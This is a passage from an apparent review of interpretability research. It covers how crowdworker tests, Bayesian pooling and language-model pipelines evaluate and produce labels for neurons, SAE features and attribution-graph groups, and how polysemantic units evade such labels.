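Guided sampling helps most with concepts that SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly, but SigLIP could do the whole test for those. It makes almost no difference for concepts where SigLIP performs close to chance, which is where human judgment would be most valuable. About half of the neurons here are in the top group for SigLIP accuracy, so the average saving mainly reflects the easy concepts.

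Researchers can also choose test pictures by the neuron's activations alone, without a model to recognize the concept. In the simulation, this was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling.

### Why three honest workers can be wrong together

To measure how often workers err, the researchers collected nine judgments on each of 600 pictures for each of ten neurons and compared the judgments with ImageNet's labels for those pictures. They chose fairly unambiguous concepts, though ImageNet's labels contain some mistakes.

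At an error rate of 13 percent, the 2025 figure, most "yes" answers can be wrong when a concept is rare. Suppose one worker judges 10,000 pictures, 100 of which contain a mountain goat, and is wrong 13 percent of the time whether or not there is a goat. The worker correctly says "yes" to 87 of the goat pictures and wrongly says "yes" to 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only about 6 percent of the "yes" answers are right.

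Majority voting helps, but most "yes" verdicts are still wrong. If three workers judge every picture independently, the majority correctly says "yes" to about 95 goats and wrongly says "yes" to about 458 other pictures, so only about 17 percent of the "yes" verdicts are right.

A majority vote also throws away information, because it treats two votes out of three as equal to three out of three. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. Let p be the probability before anyone has voted (the prior) and e the workers' error rate. Then

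odds that the concept is present = p ÷ (1 − p) × ((1 − e) ÷ e)^(number of "yes" votes − number of "no" votes).

With a prior of 1 percent and an error rate of 13 percent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7 and each "no" divides them by 6.7. Three "yes" votes raise the probability to 75 percent. Two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it to 6 percent, the same as a single "yes", because the "no" cancels one "yes".

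The final version's error rate of 23 percent makes all of these figures worse. The table compares the two error rates for a concept that appears in 1 percent of pictures. The last three rows give the score a perfect label would get if the workers judged every picture and the neuron fired equally on every goat and on nothing else.

| | 13% error | 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| A single "yes" is right | 6% | 3% |
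| A majority "yes" from three workers is right | 17% | 6% |
| Three "yes" votes out of three are right | 75% | 27% |
| Exactly two "yes" votes out of three are right | 6% | 3% |
| Score of a perfect label, one worker | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Score of a perfect label, majority of three | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Score of a perfect label, Bayesian pooling of three | 0.71 | 0.36 |

At the higher error rate, a correct label could score as low as 0.13. With three workers, a majority vote raises the score to 0.21. Bayesian pooling of the same votes raises it to 0.36, because it gives little weight to the many pictures that one or two workers clicked by mistake.

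Better workers would help too. Three of the researchers judged 150 pictures for each of the same ten neurons. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for the Mechanical Turk workers. Most of the workers' disagreement was therefore probably due to haste or inattention, not unclear pictures. In the main study, the workers' agreement was only 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Some labels there could not be judged from a picture, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one automated method sometimes produced.

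The pooling formula assumes, for simplicity, that every worker and every picture has the same error rate. The researchers tried letting the rate vary between pictures, but this gave slightly worse results, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate how hard one picture is. The formula also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If a picture of a sheep on a cliff misleads everyone in the same way, three "yes" votes are much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

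### What the test costs

Bayesian pooling cuts the number of votes needed per picture to about a third, and adding guided sampling cuts the total cost to about a fortieth. Guided sampling contributes more to the savings. In a simulation, pooling without it needed 25 times as many judgments as the two methods together, which is not much better than the 40 times needed for random sampling with majority votes.

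| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Worker error rate | 13% | about 23% |
| Saving from guided sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from pooling | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Pictures per label | 90 | 180 |
| Workers per picture | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of testing 1,000 labels | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost without the new methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
| Expected error in a label's score | 12–16% | 20–25% |

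In the last row, the lower figure in each range comes from pooling with SigLIP's estimates as the prior, and the higher figure comes from using the same prior for every picture. The final study collected three times as many judgments per label as the first, but its expected errors were still larger, so the 2025 version underestimated the human work a reliable test requires. At $2.16 per label, a university laboratory could still afford to test a thousand labels.

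### Linear Explanations against language-model labelers

The main study tested labels for 100 random neurons in each of two networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The neurons were in late layers, where neurons tend to respond to whole objects and scenes. Five automated methods each supplied one label per neuron.

Two of the methods use a language model to write the label. In Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), Llama 3.1 8B writes it from descriptions of the pictures that activate the neuron. MAIA is an agent, here running on GPT-4o, that designs and runs its own experiments on a neuron. The other three methods choose from existing concepts. CLIP-Dissect picks the concept whose match to the pictures best follows the neuron's activations, and INVERT picks the one that best separates strong activations from weak ones. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as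 a weighted sum of concepts, but this study limited it to one.

The table shows the average correlation for each method, with three workers per picture. The fixed prior gives each picture a 5 percent chance of containing the concept. The other columns use SigLIP's estimate for each picture.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
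|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Its lead over the two language-model methods is statistically significant on both networks with either prior. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is clear with the SigLIP prior but less secure with the fixed prior, where a lead as large as the one on ViT-B-16 would arise by chance about 43 percent of the time.

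*Beyond Top Activations* attributes Linear Explanations' win to its being the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA focus on the strongest examples, so their labels tend to be too specific and to omit inputs that activate the neuron more weakly. Their labels also vary more in quality. MAIA produced the best label for some neurons, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one in ResNet-50, but missed the concept completely for others.

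This result differs from EleutherAI's, where labels from the strongest examples did almost as well as labels from a wider sample. But EleutherAI worked with SAE features, which are more likely than neurons to have one meaning throughout their range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that language-model methods might do better on SAE features for this reason. The models they tested date from 2024, and a newer one might write better labels even for neurons.

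All five methods scored low. The best average was about 0.2, though workers' errors lower the scores, as happened with the perfect goat label. When SigLIP judged the pictures instead of workers, Linear Explanations scored higher but still low, at 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B-16. Some neurons have no good short label. One in ResNet-50 activates for both trains and invertebrates, so a worker testing the label "trains" would correctly leave the invertebrates unselected, which would lower the score. By contrast, one neuron in ViT-B-16 seems to fire only on Alpine ibex and other mountain goats, and its best label scored above 0.5.

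A separate experiment supports the ranking without using workers. The researchers tested whether ResNet-50 neurons could recognize classes from three other picture collections, choosing for each class the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name. If a label is accurate, its neuron should respond more strongly to pictures of that class than to others. The neurons chosen using labels from Linear Explanations did best on all three collections, ahead of those chosen using CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD, although the lead over CLIP-Dissect on one collection was only 0.001.

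### SigLIP's part in the human test

Workers supplied all 540,000 presence judgments in the main study, but SigLIP influenced the result at several stages. Its scores for a longer list of candidates determined which five methods the study included. It also guided the choice of pictures, and its estimates served as the prior in the main results. Linear Explanations also used a version of SigLIP to find its labels.

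Using SigLIP for sampling is fairly harmless, because the correction removes the bias and only precision is affected. Using it for the prior is more concerning, because the prior changes the answer directly. Suppose SigLIP puts the chance of a goat in a picture at one in a thousand, and three workers all report seeing one. With an error rate of 23 percent, the pooled probability is still only about 4 percent. If SigLIP's estimate was low because the goat was small or half hidden, the prior would almost entirely override the workers' correct observation.

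This prior could favor a method that learned its labels from SigLIP. If the labeler and the prior make the same mistake about a concept, the test will tend to confirm the label. The scores fit this explanation to some extent. On ViT-B-16, replacing the fixed prior with SigLIP's raises the score of Linear Explanations from 0.102 to 0.245 and widens its lead over CLIP-Dissect from 0.008 to 0.088. But MAIA's score also more than doubles, even though its labels come from GPT-4o. SigLIP's estimates may also be more accurate than the workers' votes, which would make real differences between labels easier to detect.

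The researchers repeated the analysis with priors from SigLIP 2, a newer model, and got very similar results. This is only a partial check, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes. A fixed prior avoids this problem. With a fixed prior, Linear Explanations still ranks first, but the order of the three lowest methods on ViT-B-16 is reversed.

Oikarinen and colleagues still regard human evaluation as the gold standard, but in a study of this size the human votes were not clearly better than SigLIP. They estimate that SigLIP alone is about as accurate as a purely human test with 800 judgments per label, or a test that combines SigLIP with 100 human judgments per label. They collected 540, so the fixed-prior scores may be less accurate than scores from SigLIP alone.

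They recommend automated evaluation for budgets under 100 judgments per label, a combination of people and SigLIP for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that. A thousand judgments cost $4, so people alone could test the same 1,000 labels for a little over $4,000, which would be a useful check on the combined evaluation.

These thresholds come from the ten neurons with known answers. Their concepts are ImageNet classes, such as animals and household objects, which SigLIP recognizes well. For an unusual label that SigLIP can't recognize, people should become the better choice with far fewer judgments.

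### Labels that workers can't judge

Mechanical Turk workers are not experts, and pooling their answers can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the test may therefore favor simple labels over more accurate ones that require expertise. For example, if a neuron fires on Alpine ibex but not on farm goats, "Alpine ibex" is a better label than "goat". But a worker who can't tell the animals apart will select both, so the two labels will score about the same. The researchers suggest recruiting experts for specialized subjects.

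More complex labels also cost more to test. For a label such as "dog or cat", workers would have to judge separately whether each concept is present, which is one reason the study allowed only one concept per label. This restriction disadvantages any method that could have described a second meaning.

It is also unclear from the study how well the method would work for SAE features in language models. A worker can glance at 15 pictures in 15 seconds, but reading 15 passages takes longer and costs more. Many SAE features also respond to patterns much rarer than one input in a hundred. If a pattern appears in one input in 10,000 and workers err 23 percent of the time, an input that gets three "yes" votes out of three would contain the pattern only about 0.4 percent of the time with a fixed prior. Testing such features would require raters who make far fewer errors or a good prior from a model.

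Like OpenAI's simulation score, the test also covers only what makes a unit fire, and not the unit's effect on the network's output.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A researcher who pays for human judgments may get a model's answers without knowing it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a case study in which Mechanical Turk workers summarized scientific abstracts. Using keystrokes and a program that recognizes machine-written text, the study estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. However, summarizing is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, and the study doesn't claim that its estimate applies to other tasks.

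The newest evidence suggests that AI use by workers is a much smaller problem on some platforms. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their submissions. A small group of workers accounts for much of the AI use, and researchers usually pay for the work anyway. Earlier estimates of AI use ranged from 0 to 35 percent, partly because some studies chose tasks that invite it. Programs that complete a whole study without a person make up at most 1 percent of respondents on most platforms.

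Language-model use appears to be much more common on Mechanical Turk, which Oikarinen and colleagues used, than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants in total and found language-model use in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific but over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. The 80 percent figure is rough because there were so few participants, spread over several conditions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16 percent of the Mechanical Turk data, a clear outlier among the platforms. The two figures measure different things, since a worker can consult a chatbot for one answer and still fill in the rest themselves.

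Workers probably use chatbots less for presence judgments than for writing. Selecting pictures takes a worker about 15 seconds, and uploading all 15 to a chatbot would take longer than looking at them. A worker in a hurry can click at random, which is even faster and would also raise the error rate. A program that operates the browser by itself would save the worker the uploading, but Xu and Malkin found no participants using one at the time of their surveys.

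If workers did use models for presence judgments, researchers would have trouble noticing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing machine-written answers. They mostly recognized these answers by the writing, such as an AI-like style or similar wording from several workers. Workers make presence judgments by clicking on pictures, which leaves no writing to examine and no keystrokes to record. Pictures with known answers would catch random clicking, but a good vision model would pass that check more easily than most workers.

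If workers copied their answers from the same model, their votes would no longer be independent, even though the model might well be more accurate than a worker who is wrong 23 percent of the time. With a fixed prior of 5 percent, three independent "yes" votes from such workers give a 66 percent probability that the concept is present. Three votes copied from a model with the same error rate would give 15 percent, the same as one vote. The model might also share mistakes with the one that wrote the label, and researchers pay workers in large part for an independent check on such mistakes.

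Chatbot use would be a bigger risk in a test of language-model features than in the picture study, because the inputs would be passages of text, which workers can paste into a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found that measures such as disabling copy and paste, or asking participants not to use AI, reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the answers. A worker who can't use a chatbot may still answer carelessly. For text, a few trained raters a researcher knows and can supervise may be better value than many anonymous ones, given how much more consistent the three researchers were on the ten test neurons.

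## Grouping features in circuit diagrams

The labels discussed so far each describe one unit. Researchers who trace a model's computation in a circuit diagram also have to decide which of several hundred features belong together, and name each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do this, and its groups scored at least as well as researchers' groups on automated tests. But the tests mostly measure whether the features in a group resemble each other, and the model's groups for arithmetic scored well even though they explained almost nothing.

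### What an attribution graph shows

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next token for one particular prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features that were active, and the likeliest next tokens. An arrow shows how much its source raised or lowered its target, which is roughly

contribution = activation of the source × change in the target per unit of the source.

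If a feature for Texas has an activation of 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to a feature that makes "Austin" more likely, the arrow between them has a weight of 2.

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, draws these graphs with a "replacement model", in which transcoders replace the layers of neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but researchers train it to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can replace the layer in the diagram.

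The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital, and the graph contains features for Texas although the prompt never names the state. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) removed the least influential features from this prompt's graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and still counted 1,182.

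A circuit diagram can have too many nodes for a person to follow, and many of them do nearly the same job. For example, one feature may fire on the word "Texas" and another on the names of Texas counties, so a researcher merges them into a supernode called "Texas". The researcher makes "capital" and "say Austin" supernodes in the same way, with "say Austin" grouping the features that make the word "Austin" more likely. Patel and colleagues, citing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), say this work takes one to two hours per graph.

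### How GPT-5 mini groups features

In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini labels every feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes most and least likely. The model then groups the features by their labels in three phases. It first sorts the 50 features that most influence the output into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. Next it goes through the other features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group. Finally it drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

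The model groups features by following long written instructions. It has to separate features that represent Texas from features that make the word "Texas" more likely, because they do different things in the computation. It leaves out most features about grammar. Under the instructions, a feature in the Dallas graph that fires on "capital" in the financial sense would go in a separate group, such as "capital (general)". Human judgment still shapes the groups, but people apply it once, when they write the instructions, rather than for every graph.

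A graph of about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 costs 61 cents.

### The comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs that came with circuit-tracer, an open-source program for drawing attribution graphs. The prompts are short, such as "Mexico:peso :: US:" and "3 + 5 =". A language model labeled the features in every group, whether a person or the pipeline had made it, and then summarized those labels in one label for the group.

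In the feature detection test, a judge model reads the group's label and ten feature labels, then picks the one feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, which resembles EleutherAI's detection scoring, it picks which five of ten texts activate features in the group. The wrong answers come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Groups made by | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Features per group |
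|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

The version with the top 50 features is the fairest comparison, because its groups are about as small as the researchers' groups. It leads by 14 points on feature detection and ties on text detection.

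The pipeline's lead on feature detection may come from the test itself, because the pipeline groups features by comparing model-written labels and feature detection measures whether those labels go together. A researcher who looks at the example texts and at a feature's place in the graph may group two features with quite different labels. The pipeline's advantage disappears when the judge sees texts instead of labels.

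The 93.4 percent for whole graphs is probably inflated too. Suppose a graph of 585 features has 26 about Texas, and someone groups five of them and stops. If the wrong answers are a random draw from the roughly 550 features that this person left ungrouped, the chance that at least one of the nine is also about Texas is

1 − (1 − 21 ÷ 550)⁹ ≈ 0.30.

In those cases, the judge has several good answers to choose from, but only one counts as correct. Few such features remain after a pipeline has gone through the whole graph.

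Patel and colleagues repeated the test of whole graphs with other judges. The pipeline kept its large lead on feature detection, but the human groups were slightly ahead on text detection, by 81.9 to 81.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 72.0 to 70.9 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. These judges still worked from labels written by a language model, and the test did not use the names that the researchers had given their groups. The study therefore compares how people and GPT-5 mini sort features, but it does not show which of them names groups better.

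People also use information that the pipeline doesn't. Patel and colleagues list each feature's layer and token position, the arrows between features, and the habit of working backward from the output. Suppose one feature labeled "Texas" is active on "Dallas" and another on the final "is". A researcher might keep them apart because they belong to different steps of the computation. The pipeline would probably merge them because their labels are similar, and merging them would raise its score on both tests.

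Some of the difference is a matter of taste. For a prompt about the season after spring, the researchers made a general group for seasons, while the pipeline made one called "say summer". The narrow group shows more directly how the model reaches its answer and is easier for a judge to recognize.

The annotators were researchers, so matching them is a higher standard than matching the volunteers on Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs. But these graphs are software demonstrations, and the annotators may have stopped once the main steps were visible.

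### Capitals and arithmetic

A test with a known answer depends less on a judge's impressions. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, 50 with a US state as the unstated middle step and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. They checked the other three graphs by hand and found that the pipeline had missed relevant features in two and that the third contained none.

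They also tested whether these groups affect the answer. Switching off a group's features lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their activations raised it, whether or not the model had originally been right. This is better evidence than a detection score, because features can have similar labels without affecting the answer.

Still, the pipeline may do worse on less familiar tasks, because Patel and colleagues seem to have written its instructions with questions about capitals in mind. The instructions recommend "say California" over "say a place", advise keeping groups for neighboring states, and name "containment verb" as a group to dissolve, which fits the word "containing" in these prompts. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on the model's neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped only 22 percent of the neurons, compared with 60 percent of the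 features. For the prompt about Burlington, it found no group for Vermont among the neurons.

On arithmetic, the groups were mostly useless as explanations. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model can add along two parallel paths, one of which adds single digits exactly while the other estimates the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums such as "114+405=" and got groups like "plus signs", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups:

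| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number the model is about to write | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87 percent on feature detection and 70 percent on text detection. A judge can easily tell which feature belongs to a group named "plus signs", even though nobody can learn from that name how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. This weakens the claim of parity on the 15 human graphs, which is based on the same scores.

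The failure may begin with the feature labels. Web texts that activate a feature for numbers of a certain size may contain dates and prices but no sums, so a labeler who sees five of them has little reason to think of addition. It is also unclear how much better a person would have done, because nobody annotated the 200 graphs by hand, and Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may add differently from Gemma 2 2B.

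### The human part in a search of 1,000 graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers look through far more graphs than they could group by hand. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, using heavily pruned graphs. At about 5 cents per graph, this would cost around $50, while grouping them by hand would take a researcher 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to read themselves, two of which they found interesting.

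One of the two passages ends "the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". Several groups in this passage's graph concern rivers, which the passage doesn't mention. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it was planning ahead. But the river features may be active only because the passage describes a road following "the North". Switching them off, as the researchers did with the state features, would show whether "Fork" depends on them. In the other graph, about a film that won an Academy Award, separate groups correspond to competing award categories.

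In the last step, people decided which graphs were worth reporting, but the judge chose which graphs they saw. Four of the judge's five criteria give a finding from earlier research as an example of what to look for, such as the hidden "Texas" step. The fifth covers any other notable structure. A search like this tends to find more examples of known phenomena. The researchers could have estimated how much the judge missed by reading a random sample of the 990 rejected graphs.

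### ADAG and probe prompting

Other automated methods group units by what they do in the graph rather than by labels alone. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt and how much the neuron adds to each possible next token. An algorithm clusters neurons that are similar in both respects, though a person still chooses the number of clusters. A language model then describes each cluster's inputs and outputs.

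Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas prompt. The expert saw the same examples as the model, and a simulator scored both sets of descriptions, as in OpenAI's project.

| What the description covers | Expert | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Next tokens that the group promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

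Each of the model's descriptions was the best of 20 tries. If the model wrote as well as the expert, the best of 20 independent tries would beat the expert's description about 95 percent of the time. But the expert won on four of the eight groups for input descriptions, so a typical single description from the model was probably worse than the expert's. For output descriptions, the model won on seven groups and tied on one. Its scores may have benefited from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both writing and scoring these descriptions, but so large a lead could also mean that people are poor at summarizing long lists of numbers.

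Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's own clusters mainly by changing their activations. In one experiment, they studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. ADAG labeled one cluster "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off stopped the harmful answers completely. But the cluster acts mainly at the last token before the answer, and the researchers concluded that it seems to handle instruction-following in general, so the label alone would mislead readers about why the harmful answers stopped.

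In probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a handful of short prompts about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign the feature a role. For example, a feature that fires mainly on words like "is" just before "Austin" goes into the "say Austin" group. A researcher can look up which rule put a feature in its group.

Birardi and Paulo compared the method with human grouping on a single graph, a public human annotation of the Dallas prompt. They took a question about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state, amplified those from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automated groups and 38 with the human ones, a negligible difference. Amplifying the 100 most influential features without regard to groups worked for six. When they shuffled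 the names of the human groups, so that the wrong features stood for each concept, the intervention worked for none. Success therefore depended on the names matching what the features do, which detection scores don't measure.

The comparison covers only the Dallas side of each swap, because the features for the other 49 states always came from the automated method. Each attempt required amplifying about four features on average with the human groups, compared with 96.5 with the automated groups. A researcher can inspect four features one by one before trusting a diagram, but doing so for nearly a hundred is hardly practical.

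## Whether people notice units with several meanings

A label can miss one of a unit's meanings and still score well. Suppose a unit fires equally on texts about cats and on legal texts, and each kind makes up 1 percent of all texts. The label "cats" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its correlation with the activations is

(0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01) ÷ √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.70,

where 0.02 is the share of texts on which the unit fires and 0.01 is the share that fit the label. The label "cats or legal texts" scores 1. Few people would suspect a problem from a score of 0.70, since GPT-4's labels for OpenAI averaged about 0.16. If a unit has k rare meanings, all equally common and equally strong, a label that names one of them scores about 1 ÷ √k, so even a label that misses three meanings out of four gets 0.50.

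The second meaning is harder to find if it activates the unit less strongly.

| Label | Unit fires equally on both | Unit fires twice as strongly on cats |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| legal texts | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| cats or legal texts | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| cats, and half as strongly legal texts | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the top-activating examples are all about cats. No labeler who sees only those examples, human or model, can tell that the unit also responds to legal texts. People can do better than a model at noticing a second meaning only if the examples contain it. The test may not reveal the legal texts either. If it uses five top-activating texts and five random ones, as in OpenAI's published data, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the random texts is legal, and then the label "cats" gets a perfect score.

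### What Neuronpedia's players noticed

Players of the labeling game often noticed that a neuron had several meanings. In comments on Neuronpedia, they called one neuron "a polysemantic mess" and others "highly polysemantic". One player thought a neuron needed two explanations unless "shalt thou" and "comes" had something in common. Another described a unit as responding to "bear" as both a verb and a noun, and to other strong creatures.

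The game didn't record why players skipped a neuron, and Neel Nanda asked for a button to mark one as a "polysemantic mess". Players and Lin discussed how to label such a neuron. One player suggested separating the meanings with a vertical bar, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Lin thought the word "or" would do, because the scorer should take both meanings into account. But he saw that an "or" label becomes unwieldy with four or five meanings, and that players could resubmit the same label with the meanings in a different order. Separate labels would avoid this, but players would need to be able to vote for more than one, and the labels would score worse. In the example with equal activations, "cats" and "legal texts" are both correct, but neither can score above 0.70.

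The comments are weak evidence of how reliably people notice that a unit has several meanings. Many players already knew the term "polysemantic", and those who overlooked a second meaning had no reason to comment. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 would have identified the same things if asked.

Some players may have seen several meanings where there was only one. One neuron's strongest examples were about sports, but it also fired on a sentence about ozone levels falling by more than a third. A player guessed that it responded to words near numbers, which are common in sports reports. A later comment doubted this and called it another sports neuron, though the other examples remained "a real head-scratcher". Settling the question would require testing the neuron on numbers outside sports and on sports texts without numbers.

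### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have given people and a language model the same units, with a known number of meanings, and counted how often each noticed the extra ones. The closest is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a study of image models. Participants looked at the 20 image patches that activated a unit most and said whether they saw no theme, one, two, or three or more. For one of the questions, the researchers sometimes mixed patches from two neurons that each had a fairly clear meaning, so they knew how many themes there should be.

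The study also compared three automated measures with participants' answers, and its own measure of polysemanticity was the best at identifying the units that participants considered polysemantic. This comparison treats participants' answers as correct, so it can't show whether people or the measure would notice more. In another task, picking the odd one out, large general-purpose models did considerably better than people, which is a reason to doubt that people have a natural advantage at spotting an example that doesn't fit.

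*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses human judgment as the standard. Three annotators saw the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The researchers checked how often an automated score agreed with the majority. Like the participants in the SemanticLens study, these annotators saw only the strongest examples, so a unit with a weaker second meaning would have seemed to have only one.

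### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song meanings on Quora and to dated events on Wikipedia. In the three sentences they print from novels, a character takes out an object, such as a business card from a pocket. They call this an interpretability illusion. Each set of sentences suggests that the neuron responds to a single simple concept, but the sets together contradict this.

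They propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from using only BERT's internal representation of it.

The second cause is that BERT represents similar sentences as nearby points. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close neighbors, and annotators can find something they have in common even if the direction does not stand for it. This would explain why arbitrary combinations of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did.

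The third cause is that the six annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set of sentences. The two who judged each set disagreed on 38 percent of the random sets, compared with 8 percent of the sets from neurons.

Some of the patterns found for a neuron may come from the texts used, so three patterns don't necessarily mean three meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for more stable meanings by checking whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single collection of texts, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of neurons and words they tested. Only 1.9 percent of the pairs passed in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

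People discovered the illusion by comparing collections. An automated pipeline could do the same by labeling a unit separately for each collection and checking whether the labels agree. Mixing the collections is a simpler remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and the strongest examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of those datasets. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

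### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the kind of "or" label that Neuronpedia's players later discussed. They studied 512 units in a network that recognizes scenes, using pictures in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "river". For each unit, they counted the top 0.5 percent of positions in the pictures as active. They scored a label by

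overlap = area that is active and fits the label ÷ area that is active, fits the label, or both.

In the example with equal activations, "cats" would score 0.5 and "cats or legal texts" would score 1. The program starts with the ten best single concepts. It extends each with another concept, using "and", "or" or "and not", then keeps the ten best results. It repeats this to build labels of up to ten concepts. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. With ten concepts, the label covered sports fields except football fields, and the overlap rose to 0.17.

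The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because the program could always keep the shorter label if a longer one didn't help. Even the longer labels left most of the units' behavior unexplained.

A long "or" label doesn't show whether a unit has several meanings or one meaning that the list of concepts lacks. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units and their labels by hand:

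| What they found | Units |
|---|---|
| One meaning, described by related concepts | 50 |
| One meaning, described by seemingly unrelated concepts | 28 |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| At least some unrelated meanings | 40 |

The label "cradle or autobus or fire escape" suggests three meanings, but the unit detects vertical rails, which nobody had marked in the pictures. Of the 68 units whose labels combined seemingly unrelated concepts, 28 (41 percent) turned out to have a common theme, so a program that counted every such label as polysemantic would have misclassified them.

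This is some of the best evidence that people help to identify a unit's meanings, though here they found fewer meanings than the label suggested. But the two researchers were checking their own method, and they may sometimes have imagined a common theme. They also compared themselves with a search over a fixed list, and a current vision model might have suggested "vertical rails" too.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of human annotators to mark the concepts in the pictures. After reading the labels, a user can add or remove concepts and run the search again. Someone who suspected that a unit detects rails could add "rails" and see whether it replaces the longer label.

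### Labels as weighted sums

An "or" label treats all of a unit's meanings as equally strong. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead, such as

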